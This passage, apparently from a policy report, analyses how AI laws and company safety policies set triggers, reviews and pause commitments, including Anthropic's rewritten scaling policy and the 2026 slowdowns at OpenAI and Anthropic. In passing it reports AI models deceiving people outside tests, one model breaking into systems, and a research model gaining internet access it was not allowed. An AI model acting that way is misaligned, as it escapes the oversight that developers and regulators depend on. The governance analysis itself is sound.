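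The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a graduated regime. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, require a company to limit how fast its models' abilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. CAISI could tighten these duties as the evidence worsened, without a new law from Congress. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from Jacobs's office, proposes civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

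### From a dangerous result to a binding order

A practical test of any such law is how many days could pass between a dangerous test result and an order that the developer must obey. The three state laws provide for no such order, because none of them lets officials block a model. A dangerous result need not be reported as an incident either. California's definition of an incident mostly requires actual harm, such as a death after model weights are stolen, or deception by a model outside a test. If the model were in use inside the company, the state might learn of the danger from the next summary, up to three months later.

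In the EU, the Commission could ask a developer to withdraw the model, but the Act sets no deadline for that decision. Hashim and colleagues also give no number of days for the federal proposals, so the bills can be compared only by the stages each would involve.

Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could not release a model without approval. Officials would therefore not need an order to block its release, and there would be effectively no wait. Requiring approval for release wouldn't stop the developer's staff from using the model, though, and officials would still have to act if a model they had approved turned out to be dangerous.

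Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators inside the company could report a bad result the same day, and the law would cover a model's internal use as well as its release. But most of the bill would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If AI ability doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time. The Commerce Secretary would have emergency powers almost immediately, but would depend on the company or a whistleblower for evidence until the evaluators arrived. The secretary might also struggle to show that an unreleased model posed an "immediate" danger.

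The FRONTIER Act would depend more on the developer and its verifier to report dangers. The July version gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, and allowed the Commerce Department to issue emergency orders. A test result that did not count as an incident could go unreported until the next routine assessment. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft from which the bill grew, unlike the state laws, did not require actual harm for something to count as an incident.

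The table compares four possible routes. The reporting times come from the rules and proposals above, except for the one-day figure, which is based on the assumption that an evaluator inside the company acts promptly. The times for the agency and the court are invented. The growth figures are based on ability doubling every four months.

| Route | Days to report | Days for the agency to check | Days in court | Total | Growth in ability |
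|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator inside the company, direct order | 1 | 14 | 0 | 15 | 1.1 times |
| 72-hour report, direct order | 3 | 30 | 0 | 33 | 1.2 times |
| 15-day report, court order | 15 | 30 | 60 | 105 | 1.8 times |
| Six-monthly report, court order | up to 180 | 30 | 60 | 270 | 4.6 times |

Going to court adds delay, but in the slowest case a late report adds three times as much. That could happen under Anthropic's June framework, because a bad test result on an internal model is not one of its four critical incidents and could wait for the next risk report. Legislators who want to keep the courts involved could save more time by requiring developers to report dangerous results within days.

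### Checks on the agency

Officials who have the power to block models quickly can also use it to punish a company. If they have no suitable law, they may misuse another. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models in 2026. Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Republican Nathaniel Moran in July. It would give the Homeland Security Department a dedicated power to order emergency action, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence.

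Anthropic's June framework offers legislators a third check, equal treatment, alongside court approval for each remedy and a closed list of violations. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and a developer would have a fast route to challenge its decisions in court. Legislators can adopt the three checks separately or together.

Requiring court approval first protects developers most, but judges take time. Suppose a case lasts 60 days, and that blocking a harmless model for that long does 3 units of harm, while leaving a dangerous one in use does 20. Letting the agency act first is then better if more than 13% of its orders are justified, since 3 divided by 23 is about 0.13. If officials often acted out of spite, fewer orders would be justified and the answer would change.

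The framework's compromise is a temporary order that lapses unless a court upholds it. Federal judges can already issue something similar, a temporary restraining order, within days and, if necessary, without hearing the other side. It normally lasts only 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. An agency's order could have a similar limit, which would leave little time for abuse but still prevent a release during the most urgent weeks.

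Requiring equal treatment has fewer drawbacks than the list of violations. The list makes the agency more predictable but stops it from correcting a mistake that a developer and its evaluator share. Equal treatment directly addresses the fear that officials will target a company for its politics, without slowing down a justified order. A company would need evidence about its rivals to prove unfair treatment, though, and most of that evidence is confidential. A court could solve this by examining the rivals' test results in private.

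### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. The bill adopted the strictest version of court enforcement. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model.

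To block a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from anything an independent evaluator had found. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. That goes well beyond *Loper Bright*, which concerns the meaning of laws, because a judge with no technical staff would also have to decide independently what laboratory results showed about a model.

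This would matter most in the zone of ambiguity, where even the developer might be unable to demonstrate a danger. Commerce, working from outside the company, would have to persuade a sceptical court that the danger exists, and it would probably lose.

The draft would also require the court to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that it does not mention the harm from not blocking the model. Judges weigh the harm on both sides when deciding on ordinary injunctions, and they could still do so here, since the government's case would be about the model's danger. But a law that lists only the harm from blocking a model would encourage judges to give that harm more weight.

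Calvin concludes that the draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law" for a court to restrict frontier models, and the main basis for this claim is how the draft would limit the states. It would override the California, New York and Illinois laws, as the July FRONTIER Act would have done, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The claim seems right for state courts. It is less clear for the federal government, which would gain an explicit power that it now lacks, though a developer could argue that Congress meant this slow procedure to replace any faster one.

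Evaluators would not need a licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The June framework had warned against this kind of evaluator shopping. It had also opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and called for courts to resolve ambiguities in the states' favour. The draft departs from both positions, which supports the suspicion that Anthropic had become more worried about how officials might treat it.

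Hashim says the draft has good security rules and, unlike the FRONTIER Act, includes provisions for failed containment and automated research. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

The draft's most damaging feature for a graduated regime may be that it would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. This attracted less attention than the court procedure. Because the state laws would also be gone, every stricter standard would require a new act of Congress, and triggers agreed in advance are meant to avoid that delay.

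## Setting review dates and relaxing rules

A legal threshold starts to go out of date as soon as legislators pass it. Lawmakers can avoid passing a new act for every correction by setting review points in the rule itself and authorizing someone to change the rule at those points.

### Calendar, event and expiry

A calendar review takes place on a fixed date, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Officials can plan for it, researchers can time their studies for it, and nobody has to admit to a problem to start it. But a danger may grow a great deal between reviews.

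An event review follows a development such as the arrival of a much more capable model, an incident or a failed forecast. Failed forecasts may be especially useful for AI. A regulator who had set a cyberattack trigger using AISI's doubling time from November 2025 should have reviewed the trigger when AISI shortened that estimate in February 2026, before any harm occurred. But somebody has to notice the event, and a company may dispute that it happened, so a calendar date is a sensible backstop. The EU's Code of Practice combines the two by requiring developers who sign it to reassess their safety frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think that a framework is no longer adequate.

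A rule with an expiry date, or sunset clause, lapses unless someone renews it. Its supporters then have to win the argument again, which appeals to legislators who fear that an early rule will outlast its purpose.

A legislature can also let a useful rule lapse by accident. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share warnings about attacks. It expired on 30 September 2025 because the Senate had not passed a spending bill that extended it, and Congress revived it temporarily six weeks later. If a rule needs renewal every year and has a 90% chance of being renewed each time, it has a 59% chance of surviving five years. Expiry therefore suits burdensome duties, such as a ban or a long waiting period, better than reporting duties. If a reporting rule lapses, the government also loses the evidence it needs to decide about the other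 rules.

### How long the interval can be

The table uses two growth rates from earlier sections: ability doubles every four months, and the computing needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year.

| Time between reviews | Growth in ability | Fall in computing needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 6 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 36 times |

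The interval also has to leave time to change the rule. Suppose an agency can accept a compute threshold that is wrong by a factor of six, which is one year's drift, and needs three months to amend it. The agency then has to review the threshold every nine months. If it can accept only a factor of two, it has to do so about every seven weeks, which few agencies could do properly.

Lawmakers could instead write a rule that lowered the threshold by a set factor each quarter, in line with expected progress, unless the agency found that progress had slowed. This resembles the "sliding scales" that Skladany recommends alongside triggers, under which duties change continuously with some measured quantity. Anthropic's June framework already adjusts its $500 million revenue threshold for inflation, but leaves the compute threshold, which would go out of date much faster, to the annual review. An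 automatic formula can be wrong too. If the threshold fell sixfold a year but efficiency only tripled, after two years the threshold would be a quarter of what it should be and would catch many harmless models. The formula would therefore need reviewing, though less often than a fixed number.

### Update provisions in AI rules

The EU has the quickest legal route to updating a threshold. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Commission must change the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or add other benchmarks, when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. The Commission's amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission's power to make these amendments lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament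 or the Council opposes this. But the Act sets no date for reviewing the threshold, which was still 10^25 FLOP in December 2026, and the first full evaluation of the Act is not due until August 2029.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to re-examine the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It can only recommend changes, and the process is slower because the legislature must pass them.

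At a sixfold yearly improvement, an ability that needed 10^26 FLOP when the governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 would need about 1.1 × 10^25 by the first deadline. If legislators amended the law in 2027 and the change took effect in January 2028, the ability would by then need about 1.8 × 10^24. The department will at least have good evidence for its first report, since Kaplan has disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26.

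Under Anthropic's framework, the agency would review each year which developers the law covers, after consulting industry, academics and civil society. Developers might also have to publish risk reports more often if AI progress accelerated. The framework does not specify how much acceleration would trigger this change, or what evidence would allow an agency to lift a requirement.

Companies have changed their own rules much more often. Anthropic issued four versions of its safety policy between February and May 2026, and the last revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Such changes can tighten or relax the rules. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval between full tests from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. It argued that rushed testers bring out less of what a model can do. That is a fair reason, but in the earlier safety-margin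 example the extra three months would lower the trigger from 1/8 of the danger level to about 1/13.

A second change is harder to defend. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first turned on its Level 3 safeguards, it narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but a company that relaxes a standard just as it must start meeting it has a conflict of interest, which is a good reason to give the review to someone else.

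### How rarely US regulators plan to adapt

Governments often promise reviews that they do not carry out. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for US programmes that committed in advance to re-examine a policy and made a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the review. Of 32 reported initiatives, mostly in health, safety and the environment, five qualified. More than half failed because the researchers could not confirm that agencies had carried them out, or because the changes were minor. Six of the failures were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other agencies changed rules without studying their effects, or studied the effects and left the rules alone.

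The five programmes cover air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, and human and animal nutrition. The air pollution programme is the most developed. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its health standards every five years, starting in 1980. The agency missed deadlines and began several reviews only after court orders, but it completed them, tightening some standards and relaxing others.

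The reviews of airborne particles also changed what the agency measured. It first measured all suspended particles, then those under 10 micrometres, and later those under 2.5, as studies linked smaller particles more closely to illness. Congress had funded ten years of research for these reviews. McCray and colleagues argue that people have little reason to study a question the government treats as closed, so setting a review date can itself lead to new evidence. An AI regulator might similarly move from measuring compute to testing what systems can do, although it could not wait five years between reviews.

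Aircraft safety is a better model for a technology that changes as fast as AI. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident, and it also studies near misses. It became independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, after a controversy over cargo doors that failed on DC-10 aircraft. The board can only recommend changes, but authorities have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. An AI agency could prepare for event reviews by hiring investigators and securing access to company records before an incident. Crashes are easier to notice than some AI incidents, however, and Anthropic took seven months to find a break-in by one of its models.

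### The recombinant DNA rules

The US rules on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms, started strict and became looser as evidence came in. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued them in June 1976, after the moratorium that Parson cites as a success. The rules graded laboratories by physical containment, from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (sealed facilities for the most dangerous work). For many experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. Some experiments were banned, including cloning genes for potent toxins.

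Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at NIH then tested the main fear directly. In a P4 laboratory, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria. They reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Specialists had already concluded in 1977 that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. NIH's first major revision, in January 1979, exempted many experiments and lowered the precautions for others. By the early 1980s, most routine work needed only basic precautions, and case-by-case review had replaced the bans.

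The researchers who had to follow the rules wanted them relaxed and knew how to run the necessary experiments. AI developers have a similar incentive and similar expertise, but they have much more to lose from a dangerous result than a university laboratory did.

The bigger difference is that AI may change much faster. About 30 months passed between the first NIH rules and their first major relaxation. A laboratory strain of bacteria changes little in that time, while AI ability that doubled every four months would grow about 180-fold. The NIH approach therefore suits a single finished model best. Evidence about that model stays useful, although better tools and prompts can make it more capable, so a regulator can relax duties on an old model while keeping them on new ones.

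### The Thames Estuary plan

Thames Estuary 2100 is the Environment Agency's plan for protecting London and the Thames estuary from the growing danger of tidal flooding over this century. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (Ramsbottom and Reeder, 2008) explains how planners decide when to act. They choose indicators, such as mean sea level, and find the value of each at which engineers must have new defences ready. They project when the indicator will reach that value, subtract the lead time for planning and construction, and move the date earlier still to allow for uncertainty. They call this date the "decision point", and they set it by the same logic as the safety margin for AI.

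The plan also keeps several options open, because the works could cost up to £9 billion and would be hard to undo. Reeder and Ranger report in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?* that scientists' extreme estimate was that peak water levels might rise 4.2 metres by 2100, and that they later cut this to 2.7 metres. The planners did not have to change any near-term recommendations.

Staff review the indicators every five years and update the plan every ten, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. The ten-year monitoring review followed ten indicators, from sea level to the number of people on the floodplain, as the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) notes. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists what changed as a result:

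- The deadline for raising defences upstream of the Thames Barrier, the movable gates that protect central London, moved from 2065 to 2050.
- The deadline for deciding the barrier's future moved from 2050 to 2040, with the chosen solution due to operate by 2070.
- Planning for higher defences downstream will take 10 to 15 years instead of 5.
- All options for the barrier stay open, because their costs and benefits now look much closer.
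- The projected loss of tidal habitat fell from 1,200 hectares to 598.

The time allowed between choosing a solution for the barrier and having it in operation therefore rose from 20 years to 30. AI regulators may likewise underestimate how long their own response will take, even if they are right about how fast the danger is growing.

The dates may have to move again. Officials have told ministers that the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, according to a *Financial Times* story summarised by Greenwich Wire (2026). The gates are closing more often than expected, and Brand and Haigh put the reliable limit at an average of 50 closures a year, to leave time for maintenance, rather than the 70 assumed by the 2008 planners. If the work still takes 30 years, replacing the barrier in 2060 requires a decision by 2030, and the deadline for replacing it in 2050 passed in 2020.

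AI regulators can also count back from a threshold, but they would need to review their rules far more often than the Thames plan does. The plan is updated every ten years, or three times within a 30-year lead time. At the same ratio, an AI regulator that takes five months to respond would need a full review about every seven weeks. Sea level is also easier to monitor than AI, because tide gauges measure it directly and no company profits from making it look lower.

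### What should allow a step down

A regulator should relax a duty when the harm it still prevents no longer justifies the burden it imposes. For example, blocking a model is harder to justify once filters and security prevent most of the damage, so an agency could lift a block once independent testers have tried and failed to get past the safeguards. The developer would have to keep running and testing those safeguards, because they can fail unnoticed, as Anthropic's filters did.

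A record without harm is limited evidence of safety. If a regulator has followed 29 similar models and none has proved dangerous, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than one in ten models of that kind is dangerous. This assumes that monitoring would have revealed any danger and that the next model will resemble the previous ones. The second assumption is doubtful when each generation is more capable. A good record under strict safeguards also doesn't show what would happen without them. A regulator could test this gradually by relaxing a rule for a few vetted users before relaxing it for everyone. This wouldn't work for publishing a model's weights, because publication can't be reversed.

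A stronger defence raises the danger level. If faster software repair meant that attackers needed models twice as capable, the trigger could also double. But if ability doubles every four months, new models would reach the doubled trigger only four months later, and even a tenfold increase would delay them by only about 13 months. Better tests can also justify a higher trigger. Eliminating the twofold test error in the safety-margin example would raise the trigger from 1/8 of the danger level to 1/4, although the models would be no safer.

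Frequent rule changes would be expensive for developers. A regulator could reduce them by imposing a duty when the estimated chance of danger passed 10% and lifting it only when the estimate fell below 5%. This would keep some models under a duty they no longer justified, so the gap between the two thresholds should be narrow for the most expensive duties.

### Why rules rarely loosen

Officials may face an inquiry if they relax a rule too early, but they usually hear little about the benefits people missed if they keep it too long. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration, said in 1974 that he could not find any case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count. An AI agency would face the same pressure, because people can identify the victims of a catastrophe but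 not the patients whom a delayed model would have helped.

McCray and colleagues also found less cynical reasons. Officials said they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone re-examine old ones. It may also seem unfair to make companies obey a rule that might soon disappear, and an agency that changes its mind can look weak or open to political pressure.

More surprisingly, outside groups rarely push for reviews, even though they often fight a rule in court when it is new. McCray and colleagues speculate that companies prefer a poor rule to a changing one, and that public-interest groups fear being outspent if they have to defend the same rule repeatedly. Companies that have already paid to comply may even want to keep a rule. In 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to cut car emissions faster than the Trump administration planned to require. Large AI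 developers would have a further motive, because newcomers would still face the heavy expense of evaluators and secure data centres, which the large developers would already have paid for.

Rules can also disappear for reasons that have nothing to do with how dangerous AI is, as the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule did after a change of president. Lawmakers therefore have to make it easier to relax a rule when there is good evidence for doing so, and harder when there isn't.

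In all five programmes that McCray and colleagues identified, one group assesses the evidence and another decides whether to change the rule. An AI law could require the same separation and have the assessors estimate lost benefits as well as harm prevented. US law already lets affected people ask an agency to amend a rule and requires the agency to explain a refusal, so a start-up or a hospital could ask for a review that the leading developers did not want. Reviews also need secure funding. Scientists used to update the US nutrition standards about every five years, but after the NIH's core funding ended in 1995 they could do so only when enough sponsors agreed to pay.

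## Making sure the response happens

A developer gives up nothing when it first promises to stop work if its models reach a distant threshold. Keeping the promise is harder later, when the company has already paid for the model, customers are waiting for it and rivals are close behind. Under a voluntary policy, the company that would lose by stopping also judges whether its model has reached the threshold.

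In the earlier example, a rule that cost 10 and prevented damage of 100 was worthwhile for society once the chance of danger exceeded 10%. Suppose a developer pays the whole cost of that rule but would suffer only a fifth of the damage, because most of the victims would be strangers. The rule then saves the developer at most 20, so the developer is better off waiting until the chance of danger exceeds 50%. Managers can delay the rule without lying, by preferring the reading of ambiguous test results that lets work continue.

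Rivals weaken the promise further. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a competitor would soon build an equally dangerous model even if the company stopped. Stopping alone would then prevent only 30 of the 100 on average, so even a company that cared equally about everyone would find it worthwhile only if the chance of danger were at least 33%.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the longest-running test of whether a company will keep such a promise. The first version, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic described Levels 2 and 3 in detail but left Level 4 and above largely undefined.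 It expected that one company might be unable to meet the highest levels alone, and hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time its models reached those levels.

Anthropic loosened parts of its policy well before 2026, as recorded in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In October 2024 it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help would lead to more tests instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, and it dropped a sixfold buffer below each threshold because it could not predict such buffers confidently. In March 2025 it withdrew a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one.

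Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change and made the policy stricter in places, for example by adding a threshold for AI research. But if it had fixed the tests early, it could not have chosen them after seeing the model to be tested. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied until February 2026, Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

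### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's recommendations for all developers and its own plans differ most for automated AI research. It recommends that any developer at this threshold make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that even its own chief executive could not get around its rules on use. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, assess its models' alignment, and get better at finding ways past its own safeguards.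 Even if it finishes all of this work, a state might still be able to steal its models.

Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations:

- If it has, or will soon have, a model at the automated-research threshold and clearly no competitor is near, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
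- If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither promise applies when several developers are close together and some have weak safeguards, which is when competitive pressure is likely to be greatest. Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause in other situations but does not promise one.

The company did add some checks. If it wants to go ahead despite a high level of risk, largely because rivals' models would create similar risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The trust is a body of trustees meant to hold the company to its public mission. Since April, it has also been able to demand an outside review and has had to approve the reviewers.

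Version 3.4 followed in July. It no longer guaranteed that all staff with regular clearance would see the fully unredacted risk report, only that at least 200 employees would. It also revised the automated-research threshold so that Anthropic would not count it as met if AI only made up for a slowdown from other causes. Version 3.4 was still the newest version when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

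### Why Karnofsky wanted the change

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and spent about a year pushing for the rewrite. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives his own reasons, which he distinguishes from the company's.

Karnofsky thought the later steps were out of reach. People generally understood the higher levels to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the corresponding abilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to do this in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

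The requirement also put pressure on the people assessing the risk. If they found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic's policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think this led the company to make unreasonable judgments, but his account is an unusually direct admission from inside a company that a severe consequence for crossing a threshold can distort the measurement.

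He also did not expect rivals to stop, and believed that some companies not far behind would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. A pause while the evidence was still ambiguous was also unlikely to frighten governments into acting, and would mostly look like a false alarm.

Karnofsky still thinks commitments can be useful, and he credits the policy with the Level 3 safeguards against biological and chemical misuse. Researchers had to build better filters, and many departments had to install them, keep them running cheaply and deal with complaints from customers. The target was ambitious but achievable. He thinks it worked mostly because everyone in the company knew that its leaders had publicly committed to it, and much less because of the threat of having to stop.

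### The critics' reply

Critics reply that a promise to pause matters only when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and that Anthropic dropped its promise just as the situation it was written for approached. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, makes a version of this argument in his comments on Karnofsky's post, saying that a company hasn't made a commitment if it can change it at any time. He reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that they dismissed his warnings that Anthropic would weaken the highest security requirements before it had to meet them.

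Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose earlier comments Habryka quoted, replied that he had been describing what the policy required at the time. He added that such policies had always depended heavily on governments turning them into regulation, and that this now looked extremely unlikely.

The original idea included an exit. METR's 2023 introduction to these policies suggested that a company might continue if other developers' work made the risk unacceptable and the company had exhausted every other way to prevent that risk. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exit and that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic rewrote its policy without declaring this. Karnofsky did not think the risk from current models was high, and he expected that using the exit would alarm nobody and would encourage other companies to drop their commitments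 when they became inconvenient. However, rewriting a policy can also encourage other companies to do this.

It can also mislead people who relied on the promise. Habryka describes conversations with people who wanted the United States to beat China to powerful AI. When he objected that China would steal the models, they pointed to Anthropic's commitment to stop such thefts. Some of them might have chosen a different strategy if they had known the company would not keep to that standard.

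Karnofsky's account supports the critics' main point. If the people assessing the risk felt this much pressure before any model had crossed a higher threshold, outsiders had little reason to rely on the company to stop when one did.

### Anthropic meets a threshold

On 10 November 2026, less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The announcement was in an amended filing for its stock market listing, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The company based the finding on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. It judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold.

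In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November finding in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so the news came out through a document in which US securities law penalises misleading statements to investors. This is some evidence that legal duties lead companies to disclose information they might otherwise release later or less clearly.

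Under the old policy, the finding might have forced a pause. Karnofsky wrote in February that crossing the highest research threshold would require a pause, although the old threshold was worded differently, so the comparison is inexact. Under the new policy, Anthropic is "evaluating the implications" and has promised further reports, but none of its plans for this threshold requires it to stop.

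### Clauses about competitors

Other developers have also made their safeguards depend on what rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, that let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

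Google DeepMind did not include such an explicit exit in its 2025 framework, but it noted that one company's security measures would be worth much less to society if others did not adopt them. In its own 2025 framework, Meta set a test of whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a rival's release of a similar model could make Meta's release acceptable.

A sensible argument for such clauses is that withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already public. But if each company reasons this way and accepts, say, 10% more risk than the last, the accepted risk almost doubles after seven steps, though no single step looks large. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards.

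Public acknowledgement is the best protection in these clauses. OpenAI required it, and Anthropic promises to admit when its models pose significant risks, even if those models add little to the risk from rivals' models. But the company that wants to use the clause still decides whether it has met the conditions.

### How outside assessors scored the policies

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the research group SaferAI, based their 65 criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0 to 100% on how fully its published policy addressed each criterion. They combined the scores into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. After the first round of scoring, two more researchers checked the results for consistency.

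| Company | Overall score | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 8% | 18% |
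| Cohere | 8% | 12% | 7% |

The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have improved a great deal without inventing new practices.

Most companies had written down how they would decide whether to proceed with a model, and ten of the twelve scored 50% or more on this. Their promises about what would follow were much weaker. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision or could veto it. Eight had no executive in charge of risk. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. OpenAI had one of the stronger checks. A board committee had access to its safety processes, and the board could reverse management's decisions.

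These scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its policy but removed them from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released a month earlier, had already exceeded the draft's cyberattack thresholds. Six other companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a policy but had not done so, so they do not appear in the table.

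The ranking also depends on the method. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while another assessor, AI Lab Watch, looked at a wider range of safety practices and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped write the policy of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, and the rewritten policy might score lower for firm commitments and higher for outside review.

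### What made companies slow down in 2026

Developers did slow down several times in 2026, even though no law required it.

| Decision | Length | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, announced 18 August | Two weeks | Safety concerns after a series of incidents |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access |
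| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model, disclosed 30 November | At least six weeks | A decision to improve security and alignment first |

Axios reported the August pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026), and OpenAI described the September one in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to Lotz, Anthropic's delay was mainly meant to give it time to secure model weights and improve alignment. Amodei wrote in his November essay that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

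No capability threshold written in advance appears to have triggered any of these decisions. The companies chose when to stop, what to stop and when to start again. Karnofsky had predicted in February that no frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. These cases do not contradict his prediction, but they show that companies will accept some delay for other reasons, including an embarrassing incident or their leaders' own judgment.

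The delays were short compared with what the old policy might have required. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would be a real sacrifice, using up about half of it. But Karnofsky thought that protecting model weights against states might take years. A company that accepted a six-week delay could still refuse one long enough to put it behind its competitors.

Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This promise does not specify what evidence would settle the question, and Anthropic would be the judge.

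OpenAI's September pause suggests a better kind of trigger, a clear-cut breach such as a model having internet access when it should not. This leaves little room for wishful thinking, whereas people may argue for months about whether AI has doubled the speed of research. OpenAI has since made the response automatic. However, such a trigger works only if the monitors notice the breach, and it covers only failures that someone anticipated.

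### Compulsory triggers in US banking

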